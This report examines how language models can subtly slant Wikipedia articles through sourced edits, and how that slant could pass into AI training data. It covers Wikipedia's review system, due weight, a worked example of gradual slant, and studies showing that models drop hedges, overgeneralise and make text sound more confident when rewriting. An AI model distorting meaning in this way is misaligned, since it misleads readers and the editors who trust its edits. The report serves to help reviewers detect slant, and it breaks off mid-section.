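# AI-assisted editing of encyclopedias and the risk of ideological slant

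## How Wikipedia works and why AI developers rely on it

Wikipedia is a free online encyclopedia that volunteers write and edit. Almost anyone can change an article, and the change usually appears at once. AI companies use its articles to train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and chatbots also look articles up when they answer questions. A language model can now also rewrite an article in seconds, in the even tone readers expect of an encyclopedia. An editor who wants to promote a cause can use one to change what an article stresses, leaves out or puts first, while still citing a real source for every sentence. This creates slant, a tilt in the overall picture an article gives through selection, weight, order or wording, whether or not its facts are true. Such slant is hard to catch because a reviewer who checks the footnotes will find that the sources support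 the sentences. If nobody catches it, developers may train future models on the slanted article.

### Making, checking and undoing an edit

Wikipedia had more than 300 active language editions in January 2026, according to the German broadcaster DW, and the English edition alone has over seven million articles. Volunteers run each edition separately and set many of its rules. This section describes the English edition.

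To change an article, a person clicks "edit", alters the text, adds a short summary of the change and publishes it. The software adds the result to the page's public revision history, which keeps every saved version along with the account and time of each change. Any reader can open the history and compare two versions side by side.

Most pages can be edited without an account. A page's history used to show a logged-out editor's IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. The Signpost (2025), Wikipedia's volunteer-run newspaper, reported that from 4 November 2025 the English edition would give logged-out editors temporary accounts and show their IP addresses only to administrators and holders of a special permission. This protects editors' privacy but removes a clue that most volunteers could use when they suspect that several logged-out edits came from the same place.

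Review mostly happens after publication. Volunteers watch a running list of recent changes, and many keep a personal watchlist of pages they care about. In a 2024 PEN America interview, *The Wikimedia Foundation's Crucial Spot on the Frontlines of the Disinformation War*, a vice president of the Wikimedia Foundation listed more than a dozen tools that help them, including the bot ClueBot NG and the patrolling program Huggle. According to *LLMs in Wikipedia* (Zhou, Cho and Terveen, 2025), a bot usually picks out suspicious edits and queues them for a human, who decides whether to revert them, which means restoring the earlier version, and whether to warn the editor. After several warnings the bot can alert an administrator. The tools sometimes revert clumsy but honest edits by newcomers, who then leave.

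This system catches obscenities and blanked pages more easily than slant in a polite paragraph with footnotes. The way researchers classify edits can also mislead a reviewer. One scheme that Zhou and colleagues summarise counts paraphrasing and moving text as "meaning-preserving" edits, and insertions and deletions as "meaning-changing" ones. But an editor who moves a criticism from the second paragraph to the last changes what a hurried reader takes away, even though the criticism still means the same thing.

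Any editor can undo another's changes, and the two are then supposed to argue it out on the article's discussion page, called a talk page. Wikipedia settles most disputes by informal consensus, in which the quality of sources and arguments should count for more than the number of people on each side. In Techdirt's *Wikipedia stories* in July 2026, Britta Gustafson, who has edited since the site's first months, wrote that editors do best when they cite the best sources, point to the relevant rules, stay calm, and escalate one step at a time through the dispute forums. Because every edit is public, editors can also check each other's past contributions for signs of bias or a conflict of interest. Gustafson thinks the process mostly works, but that less-read articles get uneven attention. She had recently repaired bias and disinformation in articles on subjects including AI regulation, LGBTQ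 rights in Nigeria and politicians in the Balkans.

### Who decides what

The volunteers decide what articles contain. The English edition has roughly 800 administrators, experienced editors whom the other editors have trusted to delete pages, lock them against editing, and block accounts. Administrators' views on what an article should say carry no special authority.

The Arbitration Committee, a group of 15 editors elected by the community, sits above them. It rules on editors' conduct, not the wording of articles, but its rulings can reshape a subject area by removing editors from it. A 2025 letter from the office of US Rep. Wasserman Schultz cites a case in which the committee barred eight people from editing articles related to the Israeli-Palestinian conflict.

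The Wikimedia Foundation is the non-profit that owns the site. Its slide deck *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia* describes its role as hosting the infrastructure, raising money and developing tools for the volunteers. The Foundation also sets the terms of use, which require paid editors to disclose who pays them, and it can ban a person from all its sites. It does not write or approve articles. *Wikipedia is built on a “neutral point of view”* (2025), an article from the University of Technology Sydney, describes this restraint as loosening, since the Foundation set up a working group in March 2025 to standardise neutrality policies across all the language versions. For now, the place to raise a complaint about a slanted paragraph is the article's talk page, because the Foundation will not normally rule on it.

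### Verifiability, neutral point of view and due weight

Wikipedia's verifiability policy requires that readers be able to find each claim in a reliable published source that directly supports it. Quotations and statements that someone is likely to challenge need footnotes. The neutral point of view policy requires articles to represent the significant published views fairly and without taking sides. Under that policy, due weight means giving each view space in proportion to its standing in reliable sources, so a view that hardly any reliable source holds gets little space or none, however popular it is with the public or with editors. In the policy wording that The Signpost's *In focus* reproduced in July 2026, neutrality means "including all verifiable points of view which have sufficient due weight".

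A text can be verifiable and still fail the other tests. Suppose an article about a road charge in the invented town of Averton includes this sentence, with a footnote to the local newspaper: "Eleven shops closed in the first year of the charge, which shopkeepers had condemned as a tax on the poor." The sentence is verifiable because the newspaper reported the eleven closures and quoted the shopkeepers.

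Now suppose that twelve shops had also closed the year before, that researchers at two universities found the charge had no effect on trade, and that most of the published coverage concerns those studies. The article mentions none of this. The sentence puts the closures next to the complaint, which leads readers to blame the charge. The article therefore favors the shopkeepers without stating an opinion in its own voice, which breaks neutral point of view. It also breaks due weight by covering only one interest group's view and omitting the best-supported finding. A reviewer has no false statement to correct and must instead add what is missing, which requires reading sources the article does not cite.

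Wikipedia's verifiability policy states that "not all verifiable information must be included" and requires editors to present even well-sourced material neutrally, though the sources themselves may be partisan. The person who adds a statement must supply a source. Once they have done so in good faith, anyone who wants to remove the statement must name a specific problem with it, according to a note in the policy's April 2024 text. Undue emphasis counts as such a problem, and if a dispute follows, the person who wants to include the material must win agreement for it. But someone has to notice the problem first, and showing that a paragraph is out of proportion to a whole literature takes far longer than adding a footnoted sentence.

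### What AI developers take from Wikipedia

A language model is an AI system that learns from large amounts of text to predict and produce text. Training repeats one small task an enormous number of times. Given a passage, the model assigns a probability to every word or piece of a word that could come next. The training program then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the piece that actually came next. The passages come from a body of text called the training corpus.

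Such a model learns from patterns in text, not from facts entered one by one. If most passages about the Averton charge go on to mention closed shops, a model trained on them will tend to mention closed shops too. The training task does not involve checking footnotes or asking which studies a passage left out.

After this stage the model can continue a text but is a poor assistant. Given a question, it may continue with more questions. Developers therefore add instruction tuning, which is further training that teaches the model to follow requests, typically by showing it many examples of requests with good responses. An editor who asks a chatbot to "make this paragraph more encyclopedic" is using a model that has been tuned this way.

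Retrieval instead means looking up web pages when a chatbot answers a question, with no retraining. The software runs a search and gives the model the pages it finds along with the user's question, and the model writes an answer from both. Once an editor reverts a bad edit, a chatbot that fetches the article again gets the repaired text, but a developer who downloaded a snapshot (a copy of the whole encyclopedia at one date) while the bad edit was live still has it.

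Training corpora are far too large for developers to read, so they judge much of the text by its source. A Wikipedia article is mostly complete sentences on one subject, usually with a definition at the top, whereas an ordinary web page may be half menus and advertising, or a copy of another page. Volunteers have removed much of the vandalism and asked for sources. The articles exist in hundreds of languages, under a licence that permits reuse, and developers can download them in bulk. For these reasons, developers treat encyclopedia text as high quality. It makes up only a small share of most training corpora, but they often upweight it, meaning they show it to the model more often than that share would imply.

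"High quality" here describes the source as a whole. It does not mean that anyone at an AI company has checked whether the article on a given road charge is balanced. Developers trust the volunteers to ensure that, and they also add to the cost of running the site. The Wikimedia Foundation reported a 50% increase in bandwidth use since January 2024 under the heading "The Problem with Bots".

### Organised editing, AI-written text and AI-assisted slant

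Public argument about Wikipedia often runs together three things that need different evidence.

Organised editing by people is an old problem that doesn't require AI. Several people can agree to steer a set of articles, or one person can do it alone with sockpuppets, which are extra accounts made to look like other people's. The US House Oversight Committee's *Comer and Mace Investigate Efforts to Manipulate Information on Wikipedia* (2025) announced an inquiry into organised efforts by editors to sway American opinion in breach of the site's rules. To prove such a campaign, an investigator has to connect the accounts through evidence such as the timing of their edits or messages outside Wikipedia, since writing style proves little.

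Much AI-written text on Wikipedia has no political purpose. A student may want to finish an assignment, or a newcomer may not trust their own English. Such text can still break Wikipedia's rules, because in March 2026 the English edition barred editors from using language models to generate or rewrite article content, with narrow exceptions. The text and its footnotes offer evidence of how it was written, but not of the editor's motive.

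AI-assisted ideological editing is the use of a language model to push articles in one political or moral direction. A reviewer who alleges it has to show separately that a model wrote or reworked the text and that the edits lean one way. An AI detector, a program that estimates whether a language model wrote a passage, provides evidence only for the first claim. Evidence of a slant does not establish that a model was used. It also does not establish intent, because a model may slant a passage that its user only wanted tidied. Slant that builds up over many edits in one direction is called ideological drift.

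### The falling cost of a neutral tone

The main argument for expecting more AI-assisted slant is that AI makes slanted text easier to write in Wikipedia's style. Sage Ross, a longtime Wikipedia editor, is chief technology officer of Wiki Education, an organisation that helps university classes write for Wikipedia. At a panel on 2 September 2026, summarised in Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026), Ross pointed out that people promoting a person, product or cause once had to work hard to write in a neutral, encyclopedic style. Their writing tended to sound promotional, and other editors noticed. AI removes that barrier and, in Ross's words, "lets you do things at a much higher scale". Editors had also used coherent, informed writing as a sign of how far to trust a stranger, but anyone can now produce such writing with a model.

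Ross added that even obscure articles have become targets because chatbots pick up new edits quickly. That speed is more consistent with retrieval than with retraining, which takes much longer. The targeting of obscure articles is concerning because, according to Gustafson, slanted edits are most likely to go unnoticed in less-read articles.

This is the judgement of an experienced practitioner, and Ross gave no count of such edits. Tone may have been only part of the problem. Zhou and colleagues interviewed 16 editors who had used language models on Wikipedia and found that making the output fit the site's norms took tacit knowledge, which experienced editors had and newcomers often lacked. Other editors received the experienced group's work well and often rejected the newcomers'. The sample is small and consists of people willing to discuss their use of AI, so it is weak evidence about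 anyone acting in secret. But it suggests that language models save the most work for people who already know the rules.

Citations are the other obstacle. Ross said that current models can produce accurate facts and suggest relevant sources, but that tying a claim to a specific source "is where AI usually completely breaks down". Oliver Wunsch, an art historian at Boston College who was on the same Wiki Education panel, had found a verifiability failure in every piece of student work that the course's detector flagged. Most of those pieces were attempts to write new text, however. When an editor asks a model to rework an existing article, people have already matched the footnotes to claims, so the model doesn't have to find sources. It can shorten one paragraph, expand another and change the order, and many of the old footnotes will still support the sentences they follow.

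## How sourced text can still be slanted

Wikipedia's advice essay "NPOV dispute" (NPOV stands for "neutral point of view") traces the vast majority of neutrality disputes to the mistaken belief that an article must be neutral if its statements are true and sourced. The sentence about eleven closed shops in Averton is a counterexample to that belief.

Johnson, Liou and colleagues (2025), in *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia*, divide neutrality into tone and due weight. A reviewer can judge tone mostly from the article's words. Due weight is harder to judge because it depends on sources the article may not cite. The examples below come from an invented article on Averton's road charge. Some are slanted towards the council that introduced the charge and others towards its critics.

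### Slant in what an article includes

The simplest way to slant sourced text is to leave out a fact. "Eleven shops closed in the first year of the charge, compared with twelve the year before" becomes "Eleven shops closed in the first year of the charge." This violates due weight, even though the footnote still supports the sentence. A reviewer may find the earlier figure by reading the whole newspaper report, but if it was published in another source, they have to search for it. Wikipedia's NPOV tutorial recommends repairing such gaps by adding material. It also cautions against assuming propaganda, since an author often presents one view because it is the only one they know well.

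An editor can also keep every view but give one more space. "The council said the charge cut traffic, and shopkeepers said it cut trade" becomes "The council said the charge cut traffic, shortened bus journeys and made the walk to school safer, and shopkeepers said it cut trade." The council said all of this, so the footnotes still support the text, but the extra detail may give the council's view more than its due weight. To check, a reviewer can count sentences and compare each view's share with its share in a good overview of the subject, such as a review article or textbook chapter.

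An article's opening paragraph needs its own check because many readers stop there. Suppose an article begins, "The Averton road charge is a daily fee for driving in the town centre," and a single line near the end mentions that a court once suspended the charge for a week. An editor then adds "which a court suspended in 2021" to the first sentence. The addition is true and the footnote supports it, but due weight applies to a statement's prominence as well as its length, and a point that takes up one line of the article rarely belongs in its first sentence. Editors can find this problem by comparing the opening with the rest of the article.

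An edit can also slant text by replacing one acceptable source with another. For example, "A university study found no change in trade" might become "A survey by the traders' association found that trade had fallen." Wikipedia's rules may allow both sources, because they treat bias and reliability as separate matters. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a government statement, which may present only the official view and still be reliable evidence of that view. Checking the citation confirms only that the survey exists and reports a fall. A reviewer can list the publisher of every source in the section to see whether they all come from one side, which is a question of due weight. A publication's reliability can also vary by topic and author. English Wikipedia's editors generally accept HuffPost except on politics, and Forbes only when a member of its staff wrote the piece.

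### Slant in wording and labels

Removing an attribution can slant a sourced sentence, as when "The council says the charge has made the air cleaner" becomes "The charge has made the air cleaner." Under the neutral point of view policy, editors should attribute opinions and seriously contested claims to the people who hold them. A reviewer who checks the citation will catch this edit if the source is a news report quoting the council and the reviewer notices who is speaking. If the newspaper made the claim itself, the reviewer must find out whether other reliable sources dispute it. Adding an unnecessary attribution also creates slant. "Scientists believe that the Earth is round", another of Johnson and colleagues' examples, makes a settled fact sound doubtful.

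Some sentences report a claim without attributing it to anyone. Larry Sanger's *Even Claude finds bias throughout Wikipedia* (2026) lists biased statements that the language model Claude picked out of article openings. One, about trans-exclusionary radical feminism, reads "It has been linked to promotion of disinformation", without identifying who made the link. Editors can find such cases quickly by asking "according to whom?" of every contested sentence.

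Softened wording is easier to catch. An edit might change "The auditor found that the council had hidden £2 million in costs" to "The auditor found that the council had not fully reported £2 million in costs." If the auditor wrote "hidden", the new sentence misstates its source, which violates both verifiability and neutral point of view. A careful citation check will show this. If the auditor used neither phrase, the reviewer has to check how most reliable sources describe the finding. A list of forbidden words would not replace this check because, as Johnson and colleagues point out, "dictator" may be biased in one article and an accurate summary of the sources in another.

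Neutral point of view applies to headings and categories, but they have no citations to check. An editor can slant an article by changing the heading "Effects on trade" to "Damage to trade", or by adding the category "Political scandals". (Categories are labels at the foot of a page that group it with similar articles.) Gathering every objection under "Criticism" can also slant an article, because the other sections then look undisputed. It helps to read just the title, headings and categories, and ask whether they reveal which side the writer is on. In *Revive the original neutrality policy*, Sanger objects to the title "Grooming gang moral panic in the United Kingdom", which an article about the organised abuse of girls had for four months before editors changed it after press criticism.

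Names can also imply a verdict. An editor might change "The road charge applies in Millside, a district of Averton" to "The road tax applies in Millside, a town that Averton annexed in 1974." If some newspapers use "tax" and the annexation did happen, the new sentence passes a citation check. The neutral point of view policy accepts a name that some people consider biased if reliable sources widely use it, as with the Boston Massacre, so a reviewer can check which name most of those sources use. The reviewer can also look at the editor's other contributions, since someone with a cause may make the same substitution in dozens of articles.

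### Twenty edits to one article

Suppose the article on the charge has 40 sentences, of which 12 favour the charge, 12 criticise it and 16 do neither. Over eight months, several accounts make 20 small edits, and a source still supports every sentence they edit.

| What the edits do | Number of edits | Favourable sentences | Critical sentences | Neutral sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting version | – | 12 | 12 | 16 |
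| Add a favourable sentence with a footnote | 4 | +4 | 0 | 0 |
| Merge two critical sentences into one | 3 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| Delete a critical sentence that repeats a point made elsewhere | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Replace a critical sentence with a neutral one from the same source | 1 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Move a sentence to another paragraph | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swap a word for a milder one that the source allows | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
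| Rename a heading | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Final version | 20 | 16 | 7 | 17 |

A reviewer would struggle to object to any one of these edits. The four new sentences report real findings from reliable sources. In one of the mergers, "Shopkeepers said the charge drove customers away. Hauliers said it raised delivery costs" becomes "Shopkeepers and hauliers opposed the charge." The editor's summary, "tightening", is accurate, and both footnotes still support the sentence. The new sentence omits the reasons for the opposition, but an editor who wants to restore them must argue that the article needs another sentence of criticism.

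Among sentences that take a side, the favourable share has risen from half to 70%, although no single edit moved it by much more than three percentage points. This count understates the change. Eleven of the twenty edits did not move the share at all, but a criticism will affect fewer readers once it has been moved from the opening to the last section and has lost its strongest verb.

To see the whole shift, a reviewer has to use the revision history to compare the version before the first edit with the version after the last. The software's side-by-side view becomes hard to follow once sentences have moved. It is more reliable to sort each version's sentences separately into favourable, critical and neutral, preferably without knowing which version is older. If the edits span eight months, a reviewer who goes back only three will miss the edits from the first five.

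### Why reviewers miss gradual change

Wikipedia's volunteer patrollers mostly use tools that show one edit at a time. A reviewer checks whether the new text is vandalism and whether it has a source, then moves on. Different people may check the twenty Averton edits, with spelling corrections by other editors in between, so perhaps nobody sees more than three or four of them. Reviewers also judge each new edit against text that includes the edits already accepted.

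Wikipedia's rules do not require each edit to be balanced by itself. Editors may add only the material they know, with the expectation that others will add the rest. Johnson and colleagues summarise research suggesting that this often works. Articles tended to become more moderate in tone as they received more edits, because slanted articles attracted editors with opposing views, the most biased contributors dropped out, and others toned down their own writing.

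That process depends on opponents turning up, and Gustafson noted that less-read articles get uneven attention. Few people watch an article about a road charge in a medium-sized town, and if none of them disagrees with the edits, the slant stays. Small changes also suit anyone who wants to avoid attention. Alberto Fittarelli, a senior researcher quoted in Citizen Lab's *London PR Firm Rewrites Wikipedia for Governments and Billionaires* (2026), says such edits make a narrative credible "precisely because they are hardly noticeable".

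Looking at edits in isolation can also produce false accusations. An editor who deletes a paragraph about a scandal may seem to be hiding the scandal. Johnson and colleagues list innocent explanations: the editor may be moving the material to its own article, removing it until someone finds better sources, or undoing the work of someone administrators had banned from the topic. The edit summaries, the talk page and the next few versions usually show why the editor deleted the paragraph.

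If material has been moved out of an article, the reviewer needs to check related articles too. Wikipedia could have a fair article on each of two political parties but separate articles on the scandals of only one. Each article might pass review even though the coverage as a whole favoured the other party.

### Choosing a baseline

The Averton count shows that the article changed, but a reviewer cannot call the change a slant without a baseline, meaning a standard for how much weight each view should have. Suppose that about two-thirds of the published research supports the charge and that 60% of the town's residents oppose it. If an article should follow the research, the final version, in which 70% of the sentences that take a side are favourable, corrected an earlier slant. If the two sides should get equal space, the starting version was right. If an article should reflect public opinion,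 both versions contain too little criticism.

Wikipedia measures neutrality against the body of reliable sources. Its page on controversial articles gives the example of a political faction that two political philosophers support and the vast majority criticise. Covering the two supporters substantially could give them undue weight. An article that follows its sources can therefore be harsh or full of praise and still comply with the neutrality policy.

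Johnson and colleagues found a formal neutrality policy in only 126 of Wikipedia's more than 300 language editions. In *A global standard for Neutral Point of View*, Risker (2026) presented a short text that small editions could adopt. It uses reliable published sources as the baseline, and local editors could not vote it away. The editor ToBeFree replied that consensus-building often ends in a vote anyway, and that a global policy cannot stop such votes from having different results in different editions.

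Even people who accept this baseline can disagree about which sources should determine how much weight each view gets. In November 2025 Jimmy Wales, who founded Wikipedia with Sanger, criticised an article titled "Gaza genocide". Its opening stated as fact that Israel was carrying out the "ongoing, intentional, and systematic destruction of the Palestinian people". According to Semafor's *Wikipedia founder says ‘Gaza genocide’ page lacked neutrality* (2025), Wales objected that the genocide claim was "highly contested" and that the article did not attribute it to anyone. Wilmot (2026), in *A Wikipedia Of Alternative Facts?*, reports that Wales suggested saying instead that governments, NGOs and legal bodies had described Israel's actions as genocide or rejected that description.

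One editor answered in Al Jazeera's *Why did Wikipedia editor block edits to the ‘Gaza genocide’ page?* (2025) that the community was following the UN, genocide scholars and major human rights organisations. Wales and this editor both appealed to published positions, but they disagreed about whether a government's rejection of the term should stop Wikipedia from stating the scholars' conclusion as fact.

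Sanger rejects the baseline itself. He says the original policy was that articles should represent all sides fairly and never "state, imply, or insinuate that any one side is correct". In a Washington Examiner opinion article, *What happened to Wikipedia's neutrality?* (2026), he dates the start of the departure from this policy to 2005, when editors began to discourage "undue weight" for discredited ideas. By 2009 they were labelling theories as "fringe" in Wikipedia's own voice, and by 2011 the policy warned against "false balance". In 2018 they added a large table rating the reliability of frequently discussed sources.

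Sanger's central objection to due weight is that it takes for granted which sources are reliable, a question it should leave open. People with different worldviews disagree about this, so if editors first decide whom to trust and then divide the space accordingly, their own worldview shapes the result before anyone writes a sentence. Sanger calls that worldview "GASP", for globalist, academic, secular and progressive. Sanger makes the same objection to the idea of false balance, since an editor can call a balance false only after deciding which side is right.

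As a remedy, Sanger would give competing views roughly equal space, accept a much wider range of sources, and attribute every disputed claim to whoever makes it. Sanger's *Enable competing articles* proposes that Wikipedia instead host several articles on a subject, each written from a declared point of view, and presents this as a natural solution if editors will not compromise.

Defenders of due weight reply that equal treatment would mislead readers. Cortador, an editor Al Jazeera quotes on the Gaza dispute, wrote that Wikipedia "has never, ever treated all voices as equal", and that if it did, the article on Earth would have to describe the planet's shape as under debate. Gustafson argues in Techdirt's *Wikipedia Banned Its Co-Founder Because Its Rules Mostly Work, Actually* that due weight improves articles because it leads editors who dispute a passage to look for more and better sources.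 Johnson and colleagues add that Wikipedia has no fixed list of approved sources. The table Sanger criticises records past discussions, and editors can still judge a source case by case.

These replies do not fully answer Sanger's point about sources. Johnson and colleagues accept that reliable sources may be biased in which stories they choose and how they cover them, and that Wikipedia can only report what such sources have already documented. They ask researchers to distinguish this inherited bias from any bias that editors add, because the remedies differ. Four of the paper's five authors work for the Wikimedia Foundation, and UTS says the Foundation's guidance to researchers breaks with its habit of staying out of how people study the site.

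A more basic problem with equal space is that someone still has to decide what counts as a side. Sanger admits that Wikipedia cannot represent every view, because "there are many cranks in the world". Editors therefore need a test for which views to keep, and they again have to argue about whom to trust. The rule is also easy to exploit, since critics of the Averton charge could claim twice the space by splitting into one group worried about trade and another worried about privacy. Equal space was not clearly the original practice either. Sanger's own history of the policy says that early Wikipedia found it reasonable to give extreme minority views less attention.

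Public opinion is the weakest of the three baselines for questions of fact. Most residents of Averton have not read the traffic studies, and a poll of the town may differ from a poll of the country or of Wikipedia's readers worldwide. Wikipedia's policy does not allow public opinion to determine how much weight a view gets. Sanger relies on it in part. He complains that due weight leaves out how common a view is in the general population, and he would sometimes divide space according to the opinions of the people a dispute affects. A reviewer can still learn from a poll that many people hold a view the article never mentions, which is a good reason to check whether reliable sources discuss it.

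Sanger's experiment with Claude shows how much the baseline matters when a language model reviews articles for bias. Sanger asked for the two most clearly biased statements in each article's opening, which encouraged Claude to find some. Claude dropped five candidate articles that had too little to report, but the published list covers 20 culture-war topics and compares none of the articles with the literature on its subject. The list therefore cannot show whether the articles give views their due weight. It is better evidence about wording, because readers can check whether each quoted sentence attributes its claim to a named person.

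On Wikipedia, a reviewer has to argue from reliable sources, because other editors will not accept a different baseline. A researcher or a curator of training data can choose another baseline but should state it and check whether the verdict changes under the alternatives. Some faults mislead readers under any baseline, such as misreporting an auditor's finding or omitting the figure that shows shops were already closing before the charge.

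## What language models change when they edit an article

An article can also become slanted without anyone intending it. English Wikipedia still lets editors use language models for some copyediting and translation, and an editor who asks a chatbot to tidy a paragraph may check only that the facts are still correct. Suppose the article on Averton contains the sentence, "Trade may have fallen slightly in the first year, according to the traders' association, partly because roadworks closed the high street." The chatbot changes it to, "Trade declined in the first year amid roadworks." The new sentence reads well and still seems to match its footnote, but it omits "may" and "slightly". It also leaves out the explanation for the fall and the attribution to the traders' association, which is an interested party. How much this matters depends on how often models make such changes and whether the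 changes tend to favour one side.

### Asking a model to make a sentence neutral

*Seeing Like an AI* (Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the Wikipedia Neutrality Corpus, which pairs sentences that Wikipedia editors changed for neutrality with the editors' replacements. Other researchers had built the corpus from 423,823 revisions dating from 2004 to 2019. The pairs cover only biased language, which a model can judge without outside sources, so the test did not involve due weight.

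In the first task, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Mistral-Medium labelled 300 sentences as biased or neutral. Half were biased originals and half were editors' rewrites, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time. The best accuracy was 64%. Adding the text of Wikipedia's policy or ten worked examples made no significant difference to any model's accuracy. Without examples, GPT-3.5 called 83% of the sentences biased, while Mistral-Medium too often called biased sentences neutral. Occasionally a model flagged a sentence for a strong word regardless of who had used it. For example, the models flagged a sentence that merely reported an advertisement calling Barack Obama a hypocrite.

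In the second task, GPT-4 rewrote 200 of the biased sentences under four versions of the instructions. It removed 79% of the words that Wikipedia's editors had removed, but only 37% of its removals matched theirs. Excluding common words such as "the", GPT-4 added or removed about 14 words per sentence, compared with about four for the editors. The editors mostly deleted words, while GPT-4 added more than it deleted. In one case, an editor had cut only the word "unfortunately", and GPT-4 made that cut along with many others. Telling GPT-4 to change only what was necessary helped somewhat. With the simpler of two prompting methods, this raised the share of matching removals from 37% to 47%, but GPT-4 then missed more of the words the editors had removed.

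The researchers next showed pairs of rewrites to 147 Americans without saying which came from GPT-4. Participants chose the AI version as more neutral about 70% of the time and as more fluent 61% of the time. They may have been right about neutrality in some cases. For example, where an article said that a herbal medicine clinic "can treat" various conditions, the human editor changed this to "treats" and one AI version changed it to "claims to treat". But the AI versions' greater fluency may also have swayed participants, who were not experienced Wikipedia editors. A reader's impression that a text is neutral is therefore weak evidence that a model preserved its meaning.

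Ashkinaze and colleagues published the study in May 2026 but first posted it in 2024. The models they tested are now old, so the 64% figure is a poor guide to what current models can detect. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that over-editing has continued. The study used 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, along with an expert's comments and the students' own revisions. Given the first drafts and the comments, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku replaced much more of the vocabulary than the students had. Even when told to make minimal edits, the models used 40–87% more adjectives and 31–56% fewer pronouns. In one edit that was supposed to correct only grammar, "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" became "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reversed the student's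 comparison. The model also deleted "perhaps" from the conclusion.

These are small, cheap models from 2025. The strongest models of late 2026 may follow a narrow instruction better, but many people use cheap models to tidy text.

### Random and consistent distortion

A distortion is random if it is equally likely to push an article either way, and consistent if it tends to push the same way each time. The difference between the two becomes large over many edits. Suppose that each AI edit shifts the favourable share of an article by about one percentage point in a random direction. If the edits are independent and nobody repairs them, the typical total shift after n edits is √n points, or 10 points after 100 edits. A single article can therefore shift quite far, but about as many articles shift one way as the other, so the average shift across 1,000 articles would typically be only about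 a third of a point.

If each edit also pushes an article 0.2 points in the same direction, the push is too small to notice in any one edit but adds up to 20 points after 100 edits. It exceeds the typical random shift after 25 edits, and averaging over more articles does not remove it. A model trained on the whole encyclopedia would be exposed to the same tilt throughout.

In *CLEAR* (2025), Llama 3.1 distorted the tone of many argumentative texts when it rewrote them, but the changes mostly cancelled out on average. A standard measure of positive or negative wording fell by more than 20% in 335 texts, rose by more than 20% in 211 and stayed within that range in 203. The average fell only from 13.2% positive to 11.4%, so it doesn't show how much the model changed individual texts.

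A model can also distort an article through a consistent change in style that doesn't favour a political side. If it deletes "may" from every claim about the Averton charge, it strengthens both the council's claims and the shopkeepers'. This changes the balance only if one side's claims were hedged more, which is often the case because careful editors hedge the weaker claims.

### Broader claims and greater confidence

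The loss of qualifications is among the best-documented distortions that language models consistently introduce. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific abstracts and articles. They looked for three ways of broadening a claim: dropping a quantity, changing a result from the past tense to the present, and turning a finding into a recommendation. In the Averton article, "Trade did not fall in the 30 shops studied" might become "Road charges do not reduce trade". For a set of medical articles, they also compared the models' summaries with summaries by human experts, and the models' summaries had nearly five times the odds of containing such a broad claim.

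DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26–73% of cases, depending on the model and prompt, while the Claude models did not differ significantly from the original abstracts. Asking for accuracy made broad claims more likely overall. The latest tests date from March 2025, so the ranking may have changed. Because some models largely avoided overgeneralising, it does not seem to be an inevitable result of summarising.

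Models also make text sound more confident. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs on political questions. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then produced another version, which the writers could edit until it reflected their opinion. They edited only 23% of these versions. About 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved. The AI-assisted paragraphs made their writers seem 7.8 points more confident and 4.5 points more extreme on scales of 0 to 100. No two models produced significant distortions in opposite directions on any of the 29 qualities rated.

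The distortion was about half as large when the model rewrote a full paragraph as when it had only a number showing how strongly the writer agreed. In a follow-up experiment, telling the model to preserve the writer's stance did not significantly reduce the added extremity, which was 7.4 points without the instruction and 6.2 with it. Using a program trained on readers' ratings to choose among several AI drafts cut the added extremity to 3.4 points, but writers then liked the AI versions less.

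A randomised trial by Abdulhai and colleagues seems to contradict this. They asked 100 Americans to write on whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use GPT-4o-mini. The proportion of essays that took neither side was 68.9% higher among those who relied on it heavily than among people writing alone. People who used it only for information or advice wrote essays much like those of the control group. One explanation is that a model strengthens an opinion its user supplies but stays neutral when the user supplies none. Neither study tested this. If it is right, asking a model to tidy a paragraph that already leans would carry a greater risk of slant than asking for a new one.

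Röttger and colleagues think the most likely cause is that developers train models to give answers human raters like, and raters may like confident, well-informed prose. The same training could teach a model what *sounds* neutral to an ordinary reader, which would be consistent with the preference for GPT-4's rewrites over those of Wikipedia's editors.

Another likely cause is that language models tend to produce common phrasing, and "road charges reduce traffic" is more common than "the charge reduced traffic on eleven of the fourteen streets measured". Abdulhai and colleagues represented each essay as a point in a space where texts with similar meanings lie close together. The students' revisions moved the points a little, in various directions, while the three models' revisions moved them further and in a shared direction, into a region that none of the human essays occupied. Such measurements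 reflect style as well as meaning, so part of this shift is probably just more formal prose.

Style and meaning are hard to separate in practice. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) found that models rewriting personal stories removed words that mark causes, such as "because", even when the prompt asked them to keep the writer's voice. In *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash revise Wikipedia articles and found that both used far fewer auxiliary verbs. These verbs include "may" and "could", but also "has", so the drop is only a rough sign of lost hedges. Live Wikipedia articles have moved in the same direction as the models' revisions on most, but not all, of the paper's measures of style. Human writing habits also change, which may explain some of this shift.

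This kind of distortion may level off as a model repeatedly edits the same article. In the study by Röttger and colleagues, AI assistance made the least confident-sounding writers seem 18.3 points more confident, but those who already sounded confident gained only 2.6. A second edit of a paragraph may therefore change less than the first, and the larger effect would come from models editing thousands of articles for the first time.

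### Whether the changes favour a political side

The evidence on political direction is less uniform. For *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) collected 41,331 summaries of articles from 15 American news outlets. The summaries, made by the AI features in Chrome, Edge and Perplexity's Comet browser, reduced slant more often than they added it. About 95% of neutral articles received neutral summaries, and 28% of left-leaning and 33% of right-leaning articles received summaries more neutral than the originals.

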